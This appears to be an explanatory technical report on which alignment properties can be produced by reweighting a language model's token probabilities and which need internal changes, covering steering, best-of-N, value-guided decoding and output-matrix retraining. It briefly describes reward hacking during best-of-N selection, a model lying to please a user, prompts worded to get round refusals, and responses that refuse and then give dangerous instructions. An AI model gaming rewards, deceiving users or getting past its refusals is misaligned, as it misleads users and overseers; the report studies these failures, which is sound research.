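# Which alignment properties can be changed by reweighting a language model's token probabilities, and which need changes inside the model

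## Three properties and three places to change a model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches the network to predict the next token and produces a base model. Further training, much of it on human judgements of better and worse answers, turns the base model into an aligned model, which acts as an assistant. Developers usually describe the goal of this second stage as making the assistant helpful, honest and harmless.

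Whoever runs a language model can change its behavior without further training by raising or lowering the scores it gives to possible next tokens before one is chosen. This takes a few lines of code, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and can be switched off. But it may change how a model sounds without changing whatever made its answers wrong or dangerous. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers worried that their training techniques might also align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies that would appear in subtler contexts. Which of the desired properties can reweighting the next token produce, and which need changes inside the model?

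### From text to token

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The model splits it into tokens, looks up a vector of numbers for each one, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state, or activation. Each layer adds to it in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the hidden state at the final position, *h*, must contain all the information from the text that the model uses to predict the next token. It typically has between a thousand and ten thousand numbers.

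The output matrix *W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary, which runs to tens of thousands. Multiplying it by *h* gives every token a raw score, its logit:

$$l = Wh$$

A token's logit is high when its row points in the same direction as *h*. Logits can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(l_v)}{\sum_u \exp(l_u)}$$

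The program then draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model makes much of its choice of token before it applies *W*. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied eight open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. For every layer they trained a "lens", a linear map that translates the hidden state into the form the output matrix expects. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the share of positions where the model's final choice already ranked first rose from 20% to 35%. The middle layers, nearly 60% of the depth, narrowed the candidates, and the last fifth encoded the chosen token in the direction that the output matrix reads. A lens shows what can be recovered from a hidden state, which is not quite the same as what the model uses. Still, a change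 to the logits comes after most of this selection.

What can it do there? Pretend that the vocabulary has only three tokens, with invented logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | Unchanged | Add 2 to Canberra | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2 | 66.5% | 25.9% | 86.7% | 73.1% |
| Canberra | 1 | 24.5% | 70.5% | 11.7% | 26.9% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 9.0% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0% |

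Adding 2 to Canberra's logit multiplies its odds against each alternative by exp(2), about 7.4, and makes it the most likely token. The odds between Sydney and Melbourne don't change. Adding 2 to all three logits would leave every probability the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so it never changes the tokens' ranking, though a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 90%, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1.

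Adding 2 produced the right capital because the person who added it knew the answer. The same fixed shift after "The largest city in Australia is" pushes the model towards an error. The probabilities themselves don't favour true continuations either. Aboulalaâ points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) that no term in the pretraining objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a continuation is typical, not that it is correct.

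Fixed shifts work better when the target is a style of writing. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) used token counts to identify which tokens are characteristic of texts at a given reading level. During generation, they took the tokens the model already ranked highly and added a constant to the logits of the most characteristic ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, a second model judged 84.5% of the rewritten texts to be at the intended one of three levels, compared with 37.1% with prompting alone. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the comparison favors the method, but the gain is large. An and colleagues say their targets concern how a model writes rather than what it writes about, which is the disputed boundary.

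### Three places to intervene

A *decoding-level intervention* changes the next-token probabilities, or how the program picks from them, without changing the hidden states the model computes for a given text. If a shifted logit causes "Canberra" to be chosen, the hidden states at the next step will differ because the text differs, but the unmodified model would compute the same ones if it read that text. A *representation-level intervention* changes hidden states while the model runs and leaves the weights (the learned parameters) unchanged. The most common form is activation steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states or removes one. A *weight-level change* alters the parameters, by further training or direct editing, and so has a lasting effect on the hidden states.

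Several methods are borderline cases. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze all the layers of a base model and trained only an addition to its output matrix, so that the logits became (*W* + Δ*W*)*h*. Although this changes parameters, it leaves the hidden states unchanged, so the method belongs at the decoding level. It is much more flexible than adding a constant to one token's logit, because the shift Δ*Wh* varies with the context. Some other methods use a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from hidden states, and adjust the logits according to what the probe finds. These also belong at the decoding level, because they change only the logits. When such a method succeeds, it is partly because the hidden states already held the information.

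Steering the last hidden state is nearly equivalent to reweighting token probabilities. If only the output matrix *W* follows, adding a vector *v* to the hidden state *h* gives *Wh* + *Wv*, which is a fixed shift of the logits. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives this equivalence in a simplified model. Real models usually rescale *h* just before the output matrix, so the equivalence holds only roughly for them. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors added at most layers push the final hidden state in similar directions, while a vector added at the last layer pushes it in a different one. When no layers follow the steered state, the results are better treated as evidence about decoding.

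Steering is also similar to changing the weights. Inside a layer, a typical step multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector, the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Steering Works* that adding a steering vector has the same effect as changing that bias, so one formula covers steering, small trained updates and direct edits to the weights. In practice, these methods differ mostly in how long their effects last. In tests on two open models of 7 and 9 billion parameters, pushing harder with any of them raised the tendency towards the target at first, but beyond a narrow range it made coherent answers less likely.

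Under the definitions above, a prompt is a change of input and falls outside all three places. An instruction such as "answer cautiously" does not edit the weights or logits, but every later token attends to it, which changes the hidden states of the response. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured this change by running the same response through a model with and without the instruction. The hidden states changed strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas common steering methods apply the same strength at every token. The paper treats a prompt as steering that the model carries out on itself. A forced opening, where the operator fixes the first words of the response, is a decoding-level intervention because it effectively gives the chosen tokens a probability of one. Everything after those words, however, depends on how the model's layers respond to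 them.

Some decoding methods use logits from other models. One kind adds the difference between the logits of an "expert" and an "anti-expert" to those of the model in use. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes another, emulated fine-tuning, which uses an aligned model and its unaligned reference to guide a third model whose weights may be frozen or inaccessible. These methods change only the decoding of the guided model, but the other models compute their logits from their own hidden states. Success therefore shows that logits can carry the necessary information, but not that the property is shallow, because someone had to build it into another model first.

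### Helpful, honest, harmless

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) made helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty the standard three headings. In this paper, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible. A harmless assistant avoids being offensive or discriminatory and politely refuses to aid in dangerous acts. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not misrepresent its own abilities. Askell and colleagues add that imitating the replies of a humble and honest-seeming expert is not enough, so the worry about surface change applies to honesty as well.

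Askell and colleagues expected the criteria to conflict, for example when someone asks for help building a bomb to use on others. Refusing is the harmless choice in that case, but it is only one way to be harmless, and it has drawbacks. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. For comparing interventions, helpfulness means doing what the user asked, competently and in a usable form, and harmlessness means not giving content or assistance that causes harm.

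"Honest" can mean accurate or sincere, and a model can be one without the other. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, and as honest if it believes everything it states. "Believes" here need only mean that the model internally represents the statement as true. A model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" makes a sincere error, so it is honest but untruthful. A model that represents Canberra as the capital but gives the same answer, because the user has said how much he hopes it is Sydney, is lying.

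The extra 2 on Canberra's logit made the answer true. If the model already represented Canberra as the capital, and "Sydney" led only because people write it so often, the shift also made the answer match the model's belief. If the model took Sydney for the capital, the shift made its answer more truthful but less honest, because the answer now contradicts its belief. We can't tell which happened from the answer alone. Truthfulness can be checked against the facts, but checking honesty also requires evidence of what the model believes. That evidence can come from the hidden states or from asking the same question with and without pressure to lie, as *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does.

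The field uses "honest" and "truthful" loosely enough to mislead readers. Askell and colleagues start their definition of "honest" with giving accurate information, which this report calls truthfulness. In Anthropic's constitution, "truthful" means asserting only what the model believes, which this report calls honesty.

A model that never answers satisfies both conditionals, as Evans and colleagues note, and it is also harmless. Evaluating any gain in these properties therefore requires checking how helpfulness changed.

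### Three tests

An intervention can seem to produce a property but fail as soon as conditions change. We can make a claim of success precise by testing whether the change holds on ordinary prompts, on prompts that push against it, and through the whole response. For harmlessness, a prompt that pushes against the change is a request worded to get round refusals. For honesty, it is one that gives the model a reason to deceive, and for truthfulness, it is a question built on a popular misconception. For helpfulness, it is a task that needs many correct steps and not just a well-organised answer.

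A benchmark average addresses only the first of these. A model that handles all 980 ordinary prompts in a set of 1,000 but fails all 20 hostile ones scores 98%. The average weights prompts by how often the benchmark's makers included them, but an attacker will use the 20 hostile ones repeatedly. A benchmark made only of hostile prompts partly fixes this, but its list is fixed, while attackers adapt to the particular defence. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) observes that researchers working on activation steering have mainly studied how to construct the steering signal and have left open how to evaluate its reliability in deployment.

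Average scores can also hide failures related to length, for a different reason. A benchmark usually gives each response a single mark, while the model chooses again at every token. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each sampling step, a 500-token response is almost certain to contain at least one, and the model then builds on it. The risk of failure also accumulates for a decoding-level change, which has to outweigh the unmodified model's preference at every step where the two conflict. Graders often miss such late failures. If a response apologizes and refuses but then gives the dangerous instructions, a grader that looks only for the refusal will mark it as safe.

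## What reweighting token probabilities can reach in principle

Adding 2 to Canberra's logit helps with one question. To find out what reweighting could do at its best, suppose that a function *r*(*x*, *y*) gives a score, called a reward, to every complete response *y* to a prompt *x*. The reward might come from human ratings, a check against the facts or a safety classifier. Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the unmodified model writes *y*, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *reward-tilted distribution* multiplies this probability by a weight that grows with the reward:

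$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/b\big)}{Z(x)}$$

*Z*(*x*) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The number *b* sets how strongly the reward changes the probabilities. A large *b* leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, and a *b* close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the responses with the highest reward.

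This target is the best available trade between reward and staying close to the original model. The KL divergence KL(*q*‖*p*) measures how far a distribution *q* is from *p* and is zero when they are the same. Score any *q* by its average reward minus *b* times this divergence. Substituting the definition of *p*\* gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = b\log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

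Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* = *p*\*. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) points out that training on a reward typically has this same objective. A perfectly trained model and a perfectly reweighted one would therefore behave identically.

More generally, any distribution *q* that gives probability only to responses the model could write is a reweighting of the model's distribution *p*, with weights *q*/*p*. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so reweighting can in principle produce any behaviour. The practical limits are finding a source for the weights and the resources needed to compute them.

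### From whole responses to single tokens

The program picks one token at a time, so it needs *p*\* in a token-by-token form. Define the value of a partial response as the average final weight over all the ways the unmodified model might finish it:

$$V(x,y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\exp\big(r(x,y)/b\big)\;\big|\;x,\,y_{1:t}\big]$$

Adding up *p*\* over all the completions of a partial response gives the probability that the reweighted model starts that way, *p*(*y*₁:ₜ|*x*) *V*(*x*, *y*₁:ₜ) / *Z*(*x*). Dividing this by the same expression for one token fewer gives the probability of the next token:

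$$p^*(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1}) = p(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\,\frac{V(x,y_{1:t})}{V(x,y_{1:t-1})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it is enough to add log *V* to each candidate's logit and apply softmax. Multiplied over a whole response, the values cancel in pairs and leave exactly exp(*r*/*b*)/*Z*. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) proves this result. The mathematics works equally well for a reward that favors harmful text, and the paper shows that approximations of *V* can be used to deliberately draw undesirable text from a pretrained model, which helps find its failures.

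To see what the values do, suppose a model starts its response with token A (probability 0.9) or token B (probability 0.1). A good ending follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.8. Good endings get a weight of 9 and all others a weight of 1.

| Response | Original probability | Weight | Reweighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 0.09 | 9 | 0.343 |
| A, other ending | 0.81 | 1 | 0.343 |
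| B, good ending | 0.08 | 9 | 0.305 |
| B, other ending | 0.02 | 1 | 0.008 |

The chance of a good ending rises from 0.17 to 0.648. To get the same result token by token, the program needs the average weight of the endings that follow each opening. This average is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 after A and 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 after B. The probability of B therefore becomes 0.1 × 7.4 / (0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 7.4) = 0.314.

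A rule that scores only the current token leaves the opening probabilities of A and B at 0.9 and 0.1, because neither is good or bad in itself. The rule can still favour good endings when the model reaches them, which raises their share to 0.547, but by then the model has usually generated the worse opening. To do better, the rule has to use predictions about the text that will follow.

### Coverage and best-of-*N* sampling

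The simplest way to use a reward avoids values altogether. *Best-of-N* sampling draws *N* complete responses from the model and returns the one with the highest reward. In the example, six draws include at least one good ending with probability 1 − 0.83⁶ = 0.67. If good responses were one in a million, even odds of finding one would take about 700,000 draws. (Best-of-*N* need not reproduce the reward-tilted distribution, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes, but it serves the same purpose.)

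*Coverage* describes how much probability the model already gives to the responses one wants. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it by comparing the model with a better distribution *q*:

$$C(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A larger coefficient means worse coverage. If *q* is the example model restricted to good endings, every ratio is 1/0.17 and *C* is about 5.9. If the good endings together had a probability of one in a million, *C* would be a million. The coefficient depends on both the model and the prompt, so good coverage on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of good coverage on a question built on a popular misconception, where the true answer may be rare.

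Coverage also limits how much an imperfect reward can achieve. Let ε be the reward's root-mean-square error on responses the model writes. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there are cases where it falls short of *q* by at least ¼ε√*C*, however many samples it draws. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a coefficient of 100, this bound is a quarter of the scale. The shortfall can be this large because ε mostly reflects typical responses. It can be small even when the reward is badly wrong on rare responses, and finding better responses means searching among the rare ones.

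For best-of-*N*, once *N* is large enough relative to *C*, they bound the shortfall (up to constants) by

$$R\,\frac{C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

where *R* is the largest possible reward. More samples shrink the first term, because the pool is more likely to contain a good response. They increase the second, because it is also more likely to contain a bad response that the reward overrates. This is *reward hacking*: the selection finds errors in the reward rather than good answers.

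In experiments by Huang and colleagues, best-of-*N* sampling lowered or raised accuracy depending on the reward model. They had Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, generate 8,192 answers to each grade-school mathematics problem, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Compared with Phi-3-Mini alone, accuracy fell by 5.6% with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters and rose by 13.1% with one of 7 billion. The generator and the number of samples were the same, so the difference came from the reward model. They also tested a more cautious rule, in which a response's weight grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. With the smaller reward model, this rule turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which was within the margin of error, so it limited the damage from a poor reward but couldn't supply the missing information. With the larger reward model, it did about as well as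 best-of-*N*.

The exponential weights in *p*\* are risky, and sampling with them can also require a lot of computation. One can sample from *p*\* by drawing complete responses and accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. This can take on the order of exp(*R*/*b*) draws, which is about 485 million for rewards up to 1 and *b* = 0.05.

Using token-level values can avoid much of this computation. Suppose that reaching the target requires doubling the probability of the right token at each of 100 steps. The whole response is then 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely under the target as under the model, so sampling complete responses is infeasible. A program with exact values only has to make a twofold correction at each step. Rohatgi and colleagues use this contrast to explain why guidance during generation can take exponentially less computation than selection at the end, assuming the exact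 values are available.

### Estimating the future

Calculating *V* exactly means summing over every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with length, so in practice researchers estimate *V*. In *value-guided decoding*, they train a model to predict how a partial response will turn out and use its predictions to adjust the logits.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes a separate copy of a small language model, called a "prefix scorer", to predict the final reward from a partial response, while the generating model stays frozen. The controlled-decoding rule multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of its expected reward, whereas the exact rule uses the expected value of the exponential. In the A and B example, this gives B a probability of 0.341 instead of 0.314. The controlled-decoding rule is the best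 solution to a trade-off made separately at each token, which isn't quite the trade-off for whole responses.

How well token-by-token control worked depended on the property. When the reward was response length, it gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model's weights on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It improved little on the baselines when the reward was a learned score for helpfulness and harmlessness. For that reward, choosing among several candidate blocks of up to 32 tokens worked much better, though less well than best-of-*N* on complete responses.

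The scorer's low accuracy may explain this. On held-out pairs of responses, it picked the one that people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train it and 50% for guessing. Preference is much harder to predict than length, and a scorer this unreliable on finished responses can't be much help in judging a single early token.

Predicting the value of a partial response is hard partly because the training data usually contains only one ending for it, while its value is an average over many. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticizes methods that train the prediction at every token to match that single outcome, and instead fits the combined predictions for a response to its reward. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) measured values directly by taking nine points in each of 16 responses, generating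 eight continuations from each point and averaging their rewards. Compared with these averages, a standard predictor had an error of 0.17 early in the response, 0.29 in the middle and 0.05 near the end. Giving the predictor extra context reduced these errors to 0.08, 0.12 and 0.02. Both versions were still much less accurate early and in the middle of a response than near its end, when little was left to decide.

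Small errors in the estimated value also add up over a long response. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model picks uniformly among the letters a, b and c, and the goal is to avoid c. Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. The program then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, a difference that would be hard to notice at any one step. But over 1,000 letters, the average count of a rises by about 1.5 standard deviations, and the distribution of whole responses is clearly different from the intended one.

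Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, consider estimates for partial responses that can differ by a factor of up to 1 + ε from the average estimate one step later. In the worst case, the computation needed to sample accurately from the target grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2*T*/3), where *T* is the number of steps. For 500 steps, this factor is about 60 trillion if ε is 10%, and about 2 if ε is 1/500. Longer responses therefore need more consistent estimates to keep the factor small.

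Rohatgi and colleagues partly remedy this problem by letting the program erase its latest token with a probability that depends on the estimated values, so that it can leave a path that turns out badly. If every estimate is within a fixed factor of the true value, and the exact reward is available for complete responses, the method gets arbitrarily close to the target in time that grows roughly with the cube of the response's length. This is consistent with Zhu and Lu's result, because their assumption limits only the inconsistency at each step, which allows errors to multiply along a response. But complete responses are easier to check for some properties than others. A program can run code to see if it works, but no comparable check exists for whether a model believes what it wrote.

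### Alignment-Aware Decoding

Preference training can provide a way to estimate value without a separate scorer. Rearranging the token formula above shows that *p*\*/*p* for a token equals the value after that token divided by the value before it. DPO trains a model to approximate *p*\*, starting from a model *p* that has learned only to imitate example responses. Dividing the trained model's token probabilities by the starting model's therefore estimates the factor by which each token changes the value.

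*Alignment-Aware Decoding* picks the token with the highest ratio at each step, because even a perfect *p*\* keeps some of the starting model's habits. In the worked example, *p*\* still gives A a probability of 0.686, so always taking the most likely token would lead to A, after which good and other endings are equally likely. The ratio is 3.14 for B and 0.76 for A, so choosing by ratio leads to B and then to the good ending. Because ratios for very rare tokens are unreliable, the method considers only tokens whose probability under the trained model is at least a tenth of the top token's.

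On OLMo 2, an open model family, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the method's answers to those from greedy decoding of the same DPO model in 71.5% of comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 40 people preferred the method's answers to those from greedy decoding in 58.7% of 502 comparisons. The human margin is a better guide to the size of the benefit, since many of the other results come from reward models or an AI judge. All these preferences combine helpfulness, style and harmlessness, so we can't tell from them which of the three improved.

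The method runs both models at every token, which roughly halves the speed on a single GPU. It gave mixed results with models trained by reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The gains were smaller for models in which DPO had updated all the weights rather than a small set of added ones. On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, these models did worse with the method than with emulated fine-tuning, which adds the same kind of ratio to a model's logits. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* attributes the smaller gains to the models having already learned more of the preferences in training, which left less for decoding to add.

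Replacing the starting model with a smaller, generic assistant model lowered the average reward on one dataset from 5.9 to 2.8 or less. This shows that the useful signal was the specific change that preference training had made to the weights.

### Where the signal comes from

Temperature, top-p and power sampling use only the model's own output probabilities. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole response to a power, which favours responses with high overall probability. If such a method makes answers more truthful, the model's probabilities must already have favoured true answers to some extent. The probabilities don't always favour good answers. In the A and B example, squaring them reduces the share of good endings from 17% to about 2%, because the most likely response is a bad one. In *Sampling for Quality* (2026), a method that combined an outside reward with lookahead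 beat several forms of power sampling on three models of 7 billion parameters. It also beat a version that used the same reward but scored only the text so far.

A decoding method can also read the model's hidden states. In experiments with language models, Rohatgi and colleagues trained small networks to predict value from these states. The training labels came from outside the model, but on new text the hidden states were the predictor's only input. Accurate predictions are stronger evidence that the hidden states already contain the information about value when the predictor is small, because a large network can compute the answer itself.

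When reweighting uses an outside model or reward, its success tells us much less about the model being guided. With exact values for a truthfulness reward, reweighting would make even a model that gives every token the same probability answer every question correctly, because all the knowledge would be in the values. Real experiments are less extreme, but Mudgal and colleagues found something similar when they used their prefix scorers, without retraining, to guide models other than the one the scorers were trained for. They tried one new model with length as the reward and another with the combined helpfulness and harmlessness score. In both cases the scorers could still recognize better responses, and the method performed about as well as best-of-*N*.

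Such a result is evidence of the guided model's coverage, because best-of-16 can regularly find a correct answer only if the model writes correct answers fairly often. It doesn't show that the model gives correct answers higher probability than wrong ones, or that it has any internal sign of which ones are correct. Testing for such a sign requires removing the outside judge when the model answers and letting the correction depend only on the model's own hidden states, as Chen and colleagues did with their retrained output matrix.

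## How much of alignment fits in the output layer

The idea that alignment changes little inside a model came before the experiments that test it directly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named it the *superficial alignment hypothesis* in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, while alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, they reasoned, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

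"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. These results mostly concern helpfulness. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malevolent. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 among them that had malicious intent.

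An early forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, argued that the hypothesis is vague and that nobody had defined "sufficiently" tuned, so a model that is safe 80% of the time might qualify. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples are enough to gain everything further training can add. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, the LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's responses to these problems in 84.4% of comparisons. A preference for well-presented answers can therefore hide a large difference in correctness, and LIMA's main evidence was a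 preference study.

In the same experiments, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found a similar division in a model of about 1 billion parameters, where a little fine-tuning taught the model the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improved its reasoning.

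### Superficial as "short"

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the disputed words with a quantity. The complexity of a task *T* at score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches this score. If the program may also use a model's weights θ, the complexity becomes

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\ \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

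According to the hypothesis, a short program that calls a pretrained model can do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program. No algorithm can compute the shortest possible length in general, so the paper gives upper bounds, the lengths of the shortest programs found in its search. Each program consists of a Python script and whatever it uses to adapt the model, such as a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added weights. Standard software libraries don't count towards the length.

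The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, and the tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which contains instructions that can be checked automatically, such as "do not use commas". Without adaptation, none of the models solved more than 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as 90 words of plain text, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of those 545 bytes are the script. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The best IFEval scores came from programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes.

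Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, greatly shortened the programs needed to reach high scores. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas programs longer than 10,000 bits barely improved the post-trained version's score. Part of the reason may be that the model's developers had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training.

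Program length measures how much information an adaptation adds, not where in the model it acts. A program that carries a handful of training examples is short, but running it can change the weights in every layer. An output matrix is large. In Llama 2 7B it has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 131 million numbers that take up some 260 megabytes. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues retrained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, they got neither a short program nor high accuracy. They also see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a linear map can read it. That is a fair objection to the word, but what a linear map can read still matters for choosing between a change at the last step and one further inside.

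### Retraining only the output matrix

Chen and colleagues compared several properties in this way, using their trained addition Δ*W* to a frozen base model's output matrix. At each position *t* they gave the same text to the aligned model, which produced next-token probabilities *P*ᵃ, and to the modified base model, which produced *P*ᵇ = softmax((*W* + Δ*W*)*h*). Training minimised the KL divergence between them, added up over all positions:

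$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_t\,\|\,P^b_t\big)=\sum_t\sum_v P^a_t(v)\,\log\frac{P^a_t(v)}{P^b_t(v)}$$

Matching the aligned model's probabilities, instead of training on outside answers, was meant to keep out knowledge that alignment had not supplied.

The training questions came from four datasets: 1,000 from GSM8K, 1,000 from Toxigen, 421 from AdvBench and 717 from TruthfulQA. Toxigen mixes neutral and toxic prompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the responses. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and GPT graded each response from 1 to 5 for harm. The harm rate is the share of responses graded 5. TruthfulQA contains questions based on popular misconceptions, and two fine-tuned models judged whether each answer was both true and informative. The test used new questions from the same datasets: 1,319 from GSM8K, 2,800 from Toxigen, and 100 each from AdvBench and TruthfulQA.

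| Llama 2 model | GSM8K, correct | Toxigen, toxicity score | AdvBench, harm rate | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| 7B, trained on LIMA examples | 5.8% | 0.86 | 84% | 42% |
| 7B, URIAL (a prompt with a few styled examples) | 4.9% | 0.00 | 7% | 41% |
| **7B, new output matrix** | **14.0%** | **0.00** | **0%** | **66%** |
| 7B, aligned | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
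| 13B, base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| 13B, trained on LIMA examples | 11.4% | 0.91 | 82% | 51% |
| 13B, URIAL | 17.7% | 0.00 | 5% | 50% |
| **13B, new output matrix** | **22.6%** | **0.00** | **0%** | **55%** |
| 13B, aligned | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

The new output matrix recovered all of the measured gain from full alignment on toxicity and harmful requests. On mathematics, it recovered 53% of the gain in the 7B model and 62% in the 13B model, an average of 58%.

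The 78% average for truthfulness combines very different results for the two models. The new matrix added 32 points to both, which was 94% of the gain from full alignment at 7B but 67% at 13B. Full alignment added 34 points to the smaller model and 48 to the larger one, mainly because the larger base model started 11 points lower. With only 100 questions, the remaining 2-point gap at 7B could easily be chance, while the 16-point gap at 13B is probably real. The score depends on whether answers are informative as well as true, so a base model that rambles can fail without stating anything false. Some of the 32 points may therefore come from better-formed answers.

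Training on the LIMA examples made both models slightly more toxic and more willing to fulfil harmful requests than their base versions. The examples contained so few refusals that the models learned mainly to answer. Learning an assistant's format doesn't make a model harmless, even if a change to the output matrix can produce both the format and harmlessness.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The toxicity score fell to zero in both, as it had with Llama 2.

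| Model | Share of mathematics gain | Share of truthfulness gain | Harm rate: base, new output matrix, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 94% | 66%, 0%, 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62% | 67% | 80%, 0%, 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 74% | 92%, 12%, 6% |
| Qwen 3B | 38% | 74% | 29%, 0%, 0% |

In all four models, the new output matrix recovers the largest share of alignment's gain in harmlessness, followed by truthfulness and then mathematics. The exact shares are less reliable. The base Qwen model already solved 63.8% of the mathematics problems and alignment added only 8.5 percentage points, so its 38% share is a gain of 3.2 points. The shortfall is clearer in Mistral, which solved 22.4% as a base model, 27.7% with the new output matrix and 44.0% when aligned.

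### Early tokens and later steps

The new output matrix matched the aligned model best at the start of a response. Chen and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the aligned model at each token position across 100 test samples. The base model diverged most over roughly the first ten tokens, where the new matrix brought the divergence close to zero. The matrix closed less of the gap at later positions and never removed it entirely.

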